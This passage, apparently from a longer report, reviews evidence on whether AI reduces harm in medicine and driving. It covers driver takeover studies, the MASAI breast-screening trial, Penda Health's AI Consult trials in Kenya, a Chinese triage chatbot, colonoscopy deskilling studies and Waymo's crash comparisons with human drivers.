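A more radical option is to reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the automation steps in only when a camera detects distraction. Drivers would then not have to spend long periods watching for a rare failure. De Winter and colleagues compared versions of this idea with ordinary supervision in a simulator experiment with 91 people. Their design did not announce when the backup was active, to discourage drivers from relying on it. But drivers who discovered the backup might start looking away more often, so the system would need to be tested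 over weeks as well as in an hour-long session.

### From simulators and test tracks to the road

Only five of the 129 takeover studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. Liang and colleagues compare the pooled average of 2.72 seconds with an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 real-car takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' drivers may have been more alert or better trained than ordinary owners, and many of their takeovers may have been simpler than those in the experiments, so the difference does not necessarily mean that simulators exaggerate the danger.

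Other features of experiments could make people look safer than they are. Participants know that researchers are watching them, and after one staged emergency they expect another. This expectation can speed up their response, as the one-second improvement on a second takeover shows. An owner who has driven for months without an emergency is more like a participant facing the first emergency, but has had much longer to grow to trust the car.

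The test-track experiment with the Volvo was more realistic than a simulator, but it had no other traffic and used soft obstacles. Some drivers might have reacted faster to a real stopped car. Others might have had more trouble on a real road because they would also have had to check whether the next lane was clear. The 28% figure is therefore good evidence that a driver who is watching can fail to act, but a poor estimate of how often that happens on a highway.

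A study of everyday driving by Klauer and colleagues gives some support to the evidence on glances. Glances inside the car of more than two seconds roughly tripled the risk of a crash. This is a much smaller difference than in Horrey and Wickens's simulator, although the two studies measured risk differently. The drivers in Klauer's study were not supervising automation either.

None of these experiments tested remote assistants, and the results may not apply to them, because assistants answer occasional questions instead of continuously watching one road. The closest comparison is Kosovicheva and colleagues' task, in which people also judged brief road scenes from outside the car. If assistants almost always see harmless scenes, they too might require stronger evidence before reporting a danger.

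A company could test this by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the questions its staff receive. It could vary how often a scene contains a hazard and how clear the picture is, then compare the errors. The results might help explain mistakes like the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin.

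## Trials and statistics from everyday use: is there less harm overall?

Studies of how people respond to wrong advice or a failing car usually include far more errors than occur in everyday use. To find out whether AI reduces harm overall, researchers have to compare medical care or driving with and without AI, while the AI makes errors only as often as it normally does.

### Breast screening in Sweden

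The MASAI trial tested AI in Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

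| Result | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to Sánchez.

An interval cancer is a cancer that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Radiologists could have found some of these cancers at screening. The plausible range for the AI group is from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the AI met their standard, but the trial doesn't prove that it reduced interval cancers.

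The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, but adding the first two rows of the table shows that doctors diagnosed about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years otherwise. Some may be dangerous tumours that doctors caught early. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case she was treated unnecessarily. The trial did not measure this kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had reached stage T2 or higher (38 against 48), which is somewhat reassuring.

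### Large losses on a few cases

MASAI's results are compatible with the eye-tracking experiment in which readers' sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers the AI had missed. Under the break-even condition, such a loss matters much less if the AI seldom misses a cancer that readers would have found.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives a rough idea of how often that happens. It used past mammograms to test the version of the AI used in MASAI. The AI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45.0% of the interval cancers.

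Suppose 1,000 women have cancer and radiologists working without AI find 738 of the cancers, the same proportion as in MASAI's standard group. At those rates, the AI gives its highest score to 643 of the 738 and a lower score to the other 95. It also gives its highest score to 118 of the 262 cancers that the radiologists would have missed. If the AI makes radiologists overlook 45% of the 95, the same relative loss as in the eye-tracking experiment, screening misses 43 cancers it would otherwise have found. Screening with AI still finds more cancers overall if the radiologists find more than 43 of the 118, or a little over a third.

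The figures come from different groups of women, and the AI may still mark a tumour in an examination that scores 9. In MASAI, a second radiologist also read the highest-scoring examinations, while the readers in the experiment worked alone. So the calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that AI can badly mislead readers on some cancers and still help them find more in total.

### AI Consult in Kenya

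Primary care clinicians must diagnose almost anyone who walks in. AI Consult is a tool for this work at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship.

The LLM GPT-4o checks notes, test orders, diagnoses and treatment plans in the background as an officer enters them. A green sign means it has found no problem, a yellow sign offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and a red sign gives a warning that the officer must acknowledge. The officer makes every final decision, and generally enters a decision before seeing advice about it.

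In this arrangement, the software can alert the person to something they overlooked. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a whoosh through the stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

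*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to Penda clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool. Physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

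At first, clinicians ignored many of the warnings. Penda could measure this because the software also ran in the background for clinicians who couldn't see its warnings. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than those who didn't. Penda judged most of the warnings to be sound, so it began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. The clinicians then acted on more warnings, and the tool's benefit grew. They also seem to have learned from it, because the share of visits that triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%.

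The reductions in errors may overstate the benefit to patients because the physicians judged only the written record. A clinician who is reminded to write more down will seem to make fewer errors, even if the patient receives the same care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

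A study can avoid the problem with notes by having a doctor see the same patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that did this at two clinics in Nigeria. On-site physicians treated the same patients as the health workers, and assessed the workers' plans from before and after LLM feedback without knowing which was which.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of Penda's tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and symptoms that do not clear up.

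Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, but the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one.

Reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI. This may have made little difference to outcomes because most patients in primary care recover anyway. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

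The trial also provides some evidence about overreliance, which seems to have been a much smaller problem at Penda than officers not following sound advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts thought the officer's decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 716. Even if those 716 included all 195 cases of full compliance and the other 82 warnings, which were neutral or unsafe, there would still be at least 439 cases in which an officer did not fully follow sound advice and had no good reason.

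Pairing a clinician with AI often fails to make full use of both. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. But fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately.

### The PreA chatbot in China

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of whether doctors adopt an LLM's assessments in practice. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two medical centres in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to PreA, a chatbot that asks about symptoms and writes a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes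 with patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes with patients who had not used it.

The researchers trained a classifier to tell whether a doctor had written a note with or without a PreA report, and it did little better than guessing. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

It is good evidence against copying, but the trial's design made copying difficult. Doctors read the report on the patient's phone so that they couldn't paste it into their notes. A doctor could still have accepted PreA's diagnosis and reworded it. If PreA was usually right, the notes would look much the same whether the doctors followed it or reasoned for themselves. PreA's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's in 66.7% of the cases the researchers compared and conflicted in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the doctor had not written down a diagnosis.

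To detect automation bias, researchers would need to find the cases where PreA was wrong and see what the doctors did. The trial's main outcomes were consultation length, the usefulness of the report and how easy patients found it to communicate, none of which measures whether patients got the right treatment.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Many trials compare doctors' work with AI to the same doctors' work without it. The comparison is fair only if using AI doesn't change how the doctors work when it is off.

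*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland before and after the centres introduced AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some days and not on others. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, the figure for colonoscopies without AI was 145 of 648 (22.4%).

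The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be surprising if they had lost much skill in three months. They may instead have got used to the software's help and searched less carefully on days without it, which would be closer to complacency.

The drop may also have other causes. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so the season, the workload or the mix of patients could have differed. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

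The doctors also found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods. If their skill did decline, they seem to have become worse mainly at finding less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a moderate fall in their detection.

A later study from Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. These are the shares of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

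| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. But the Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline like the one in Poland if that decline mostly affected small polyps. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study, calls that study's result a reassuring signal too. Overall, the evidence that AI erodes doctors' skill is weak.

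Even if the Polish result is right, AI could still do more good than harm. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic gained 8.1 points when the software was on and lost 6 when it was off, its overall detection rate would rise as long as it used the software in more than about 43% of colonoscopies. But the 8.1 points could overstate the benefit. If some doctors in those trials had become careless without AI, part of the difference would reflect their worse performance without it.

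### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes in which anyone was reported injured | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
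|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Overall, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure implies about three such crashes instead of 58. Three crashes are too few to compare deaths separately.

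Waymo did this analysis itself. Its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculations. The benchmark comes from police reports and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles where Waymo operates. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the figure for human drivers' injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police.

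These choices affect the result, but probably not enough to explain it. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The human benchmark also ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in every city. If the Phoenix benchmark applied to every city, Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 would still be 66% lower.

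A bigger limitation is that the benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and cars without modern safety features. That is a reasonable standard for judging how Waymo affects a city's streets today, but it doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo has worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a comparison with newer cars, and says there is no suitable public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes.

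*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. David Zuby, the IIHS's chief research officer, has praised Waymo for publishing details that allow independent research, though this is not an endorsement of its conclusions. The result would be more convincing if researchers with no ties to Waymo repeated the analysis. Still, the difference is so large that errors in the benchmark are unlikely to explain all of it, and it is the strongest evidence that an AI driving system reduces injuries on city streets.

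### Insurance and crash data on partial automation

Researchers cannot make a similar comparison for partial automation from the federal crash reports, because the reports don't include how many miles people drove with the systems on. Even a carmaker that knows the mileage can easily produce a misleading figure. Suppose partial automation has no effect on crashes, and drivers crash once every 2 million miles on highways and once every 500,000 miles on city streets. If they use the system on highways but not on city streets, driving with it on will look four times as safe as driving with it off.

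Insurance records help because insurers know how many cars of each model they cover, and they hear about crashes that the carmaker never detects. In 2024, the IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined insurance claims and police-reported crashes for BMW and Nissan models with and without partial automation. They found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by automatic braking and other crash-avoidance features.

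Partial automation may still have an effect. Insurers usually don't know whether the system was on, and many owners use it for only a small part of their driving. If a system halved the crash rate but owners used it only in driving that would otherwise account for a tenth of their crashes, total crashes would fall by just 5%. A decrease that small is easy to miss, as is a small increase in risk.

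Automatic pedestrian braking, which gives drivers little reason to stop watching the road, has reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter. With partial automation, by contrast, drivers may pay less attention, which could cancel some or all of any safety benefit from steadier steering. The claims data would show only the net result.

### What the totals hide

Crash totals leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (December 2025) reported that Waymo, when asked about the federal investigation, pointed to a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. That may well be true, but none of the illegal passes in Austin had injured anyone, so the injury figures don't include them. The overall record is a good reason to allow robotaxis in a city, but it has little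 bearing on whether they should have kept running near school buses before Waymo had fixed the fault.

Rare, severe errors are also easy to miss in a trial. Reviewers in Agweyu and colleagues' trial attributed no serious harm to AI Consult among roughly 4,700 patients. But if the tool seriously harmed one patient in every 1,600, there would be about a 5% chance that a trial of that size included no cases. At that rate, a network with more than 1,000 visits a day, like Penda, could have a case every day or two. Sánchez points out that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit, but seldom large enough to detect harm.

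An average can also improve while some people are worse off. In MASAI, sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points, which means screening found 67 more of every 1,000 cancers. Perhaps 67 women gained and nobody lost, or perhaps 100 gained and 33 had cancers missed that radiologists would have found without AI. The trial cannot show which happened, because each woman had only one kind of screening. The public-health result is the same either way, but in the second case the AI system would have harmed those 33 women.

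Sometimes the losses fall on a particular group. Sánchez describes an audit of software that selected US patients for extra care, using past healthcare spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. When the auditors simulated a version based on illness itself, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted spending accurately, so a test of its overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

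Finally, a system can change after a trial ends. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score did not rise. The newer version should therefore lead radiologists to overlook fewer of the cancers they would otherwise find, but it should not help them find more of those they already miss.

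The conditions in which an AI is used can change even if its software stays the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from England's health service, and the AI found more cancers than the first human reader. When the AI was run at 12 working sites, the new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset its threshold for flagging a case.

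An injury rate calculated over a service's whole history can hide a recent fault. If a faulty update doubled the injury rate of Waymo's cars for the latest 10 million of their 271 million miles, the overall rate would rise by less than 4%. Waymo introduced its school-bus fault in an ordinary software update, so regulators need figures for each recent version as well as the overall rate.
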